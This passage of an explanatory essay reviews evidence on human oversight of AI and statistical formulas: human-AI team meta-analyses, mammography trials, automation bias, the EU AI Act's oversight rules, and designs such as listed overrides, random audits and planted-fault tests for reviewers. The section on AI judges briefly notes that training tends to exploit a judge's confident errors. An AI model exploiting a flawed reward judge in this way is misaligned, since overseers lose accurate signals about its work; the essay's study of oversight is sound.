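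### When a person reviews the machine's answer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but using only the stronger of the two, whether people or AI, did better than the combination by 0.23.

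The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in two experiments from the meta-analysis that used the same design. It also gives the median scores from a trial that Sánchez reviews, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4.

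| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74 | 92 | 76 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI's answer. People who could barely spot a fake review had little basis for overruling an AI that was better at it. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results mostly concern that arrangement. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, but far too imprecise to show that dividing the work helps.

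All these experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has become much stronger since. If the pattern still holds, giving people the final say may now lower accuracy on many tasks where it once raised it.

The people in these experiments also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. When participants got the AI's explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty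 around that figure includes zero. No experiment varied only the feedback, so the difference may have other causes.

### Why AI helped in breast screening

The Swedish mammography trial seems to contradict the meta-analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. For the other half, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

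Part of the contradiction disappears when we look at the same comparison in both studies. The trial compared radiologists with AI to radiologists without it, and on that comparison the meta-analysis also found a clear benefit. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. It found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, while one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review. The confidence intervals overlap, but AI alone and the two radiologists performed similarly, which leaves room for a combination to help.

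The Swedish trial also divided the work differently. The AI directed the radiologists' attention, and the radiologists decided which women to call back. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis has to redo much of the diagnostic work. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helped with scans and not with written cases, but nobody has tested it directly.

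Wrong suggestions from an AI can still mislead radiologists. In one experiment, 27 of them read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, many more than a real system would get wrong, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a clinic. In another small study, ten British readers looked at cancers that an AI system had missed. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first is therefore not an independent check on it.

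### Combining human and AI raters

Similar results appear when people and AI systems rate the outputs of other AI systems. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind studied people who checked facts in AI-written answers. Combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence gave more accurate results than using either alone. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the evidence it had found. In 2024, OpenAI found that programmers working with a model trained to criticize code caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

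Sending the cases an AI judge is unsure about to human raters improves accuracy only if the raters do better than the AI on those cases. Suppose the AI is confident about 70% of answers and right on 95% of those, but right on only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 84.5%. If human raters are right on 80% of the unsure cases, sending them those cases raises accuracy to 90.5%. If the raters also find those cases hard and get only 60% right, accuracy stays at 84.5%. Either way, no human checks the 3.5% of answers on which the AI is confident but wrong. Training is most likely to exploit those errors, so some confident verdicts need human checks too.

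### Laws that require human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

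The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the act in July 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives their new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

The article does not require a person to review every decision, or require evidence that overseers improve decisions. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. How much the second person helps depends on how independent the two checks are. If each checker wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 1%. If the second checker instead accepts 60% of the false matches the first accepted, 6% get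 through.

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. In his view, the policies make it easier for agencies to defend using flawed algorithms, while the blame for errors can fall on the person overseeing the algorithm. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would review both before the system goes into use.

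The bail studies and the meta-analysis support the first part of Green's argument, at least where the person's task is to improve individual predictions. It is harder to test whether oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse systems, because nobody can observe what the agencies would have done without the rules. Defenders of the rules can also point out that someone who judges individual defendants poorly may still notice when a system starts to flag everyone, and a stop button is useful then. But doctors used the Epic sepsis formula in hundreds of hospitals without recognizing how badly it performed, so people who see one case at a time can miss even large failures.

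Telling people about automation bias may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately flawed advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the awareness requirement would be hard to enforce and that the act, by focusing on providers, neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias.

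Overseers may also lose the skills they need. At four Polish centers, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterward. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

### Why people abandon formulas

Some people trust a machine too much, but others drop a good formula after seeing it fail. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made "obvious errors," though Dawes knew of no clinician who had done better. He thought people remember the striking case in which someone beat the odds and forget the ordinary cases in which the formula was right and they were wrong.

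In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants earn money by betting on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. In later experiments, participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

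Ordinary people are often willing to trust a formula at first. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that they often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, though experienced professionals did not.

These findings give a practical reason to allow small adjustments even when they do slight harm. In Kuncel and colleagues' hiring studies, formulas predicted job performance with a validity of .44 (.40 under the stricter correction), compared with .28 for experts. If managers' adjustments lowered the formula's validity to .38, the employer would still predict performance much better than if the managers refused to use the formula and relied on their own judgment. But an obvious error can also be the first sign of a missing cue. The hospital could have recorded the errors and looked for something they had in common before it gave up on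 the formula.

### Four designs compared

There are several ways to use what people know without asking them to approve every verdict.

| Design | What people contribute | Main weakness | If nobody can observe the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's verdict as one more cue | An independent judgment of each case | Cannot settle a rare case by itself | Works, but someone has to guess the weight |
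| Overrides for listed reasons | A fact that the formula lacks | Misses reasons that nobody listed | Auditors can check the fact but not the benefit |
| Published weights | Criticism of the cues and priorities | Makes the score easier to game | Works for debating values, but not for testing predictions |
| Random audits by outcome | An investigation of what happened | Slow, and weak on rare failures | Does not work |

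If the expert's verdict is used as a cue in the model, the expert has to judge the case before seeing the model's score, or the verdict will partly repeat it. ScreenTrustCAD used the same idea with the roles reversed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Berger and colleagues consider it well documented that statistically combining independent human and AI judgments can beat either alone.

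The gain from adding an expert's judgment to a formula depends on how much the expert knows that the formula leaves out. Suppose the formula's predictions have a validity (correlation with the outcome) of .40 and the expert's have .30. If the two sets of predictions correlate .5, their best weighted sum has a validity of .42. If they correlate only .2, it reaches .46. An expert with a validity of .20 whose predictions correlate .5 with the formula's adds nothing, and giving that expert equal weight would lower the validity to .35. Without outcomes to fit the weights, it is safer to give the expert's verdict a modest weight.

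**Overrides for listed reasons.** The expert can override the formula by choosing a reason from a list, stating the fact behind it, and recording the override before anyone knows the outcome. This handles broken-leg cases, where a rare fact makes the formula's prediction wrong and a single cue with modest weight can't correct it. The organization also keeps the formula's answer so that it can compare the two later. If the expert's reason isn't on the list, the case could wait until a second person has examined it.

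Dawes saw a fairness problem in admitting someone with a low score because of a special talent. The committee also turns away someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. If the committee accepts a reason for one applicant, it should therefore check the other files for similar reasons. If a reason keeps proving useful, the committee should add it to the formula.

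Scoring the overrides takes time. If 26 of an expert's 40 overrides turn out to be right, the 95% confidence interval for the expert's true success rate runs from about 50% to 80%. Pooling all experts' overrides by reason gives an answer sooner than judging each expert separately, and it helps the organization decide which reasons to keep on the list.

If a formula's weights are published, outsiders can object to them before anyone has been harmed. They might have spotted the double counting in Denver. Publishing the weights helps less with a reward model, because its final layer has thousands of weights on unlabeled numbers. Developers could instead publish an approximation with readable features, like the one Revel and colleagues made. The more openly a formula is published, the more easily people can game it, so published formulas also need audits where those being scored can change their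 behavior.

In a random audit, investigators pick cases at random, find out what happened, and compare the outcome with both the formula's answer and the person's. The audit has to include cases that raised no alarm. Reviewing the sepsis formula's alerts would have shown that about 88% were false, but only checking the other patients could show that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. If an audit of 300 random cases finds no failures, investigators can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but that limit isn't very reassuring if the failures are deadly.

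An audit can begin before a system affects anyone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google ran its mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites without using the results in patients' care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the team had to reset the threshold for flagging a scan. Audits also give reviewers the feedback that most of the human–AI experiments left out. Dawes wanted clinicians to write down their predictions in advance so that they could not remember only their successes.

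Sánchez proposes that hospitals also track how often doctors disagree with the AI and test how well the doctors work without it, though nobody has yet shown that these measures improve safety. The number of overrides is ambiguous by itself, because very few could mean either that the system is excellent or that nobody is paying attention.

### When nobody can observe the outcome

Organizations such as bail courts see the outcomes of only some of their decisions. Such an organization can sometimes follow the formula in a random share of the cases where an expert wants to overrule it, as the car parts retailer did. This is reasonable for a slow-selling part, but not when the expert has noticed a dangerous dose.

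Much of what chatbots write may have no outcome to collect. Developers can instead have a few experts spend an hour on an answer that an ordinary rater judged in a minute, and treat the experts' verdict as the reference. This catches errors due to haste or lack of knowledge, but not errors that the experts share. Developers can also plant answers with known faults among the real ones and count how many faults the reviewers catch. A reviewer who misses half of the planted faults is unlikely to catch most of the real ones, unless those are easier to see.

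Another test, which doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts, is to show reviewers the same answers again some weeks later. If they reverse 20% of their yes-or-no verdicts, at least 10% of their verdicts across both rounds must be wrong, because one verdict in each reversed pair is wrong. A formula always gives the same answer the same score, so it passes this test even when it is consistently wrong. Finding those errors still takes a person who can recognize a bad answer.
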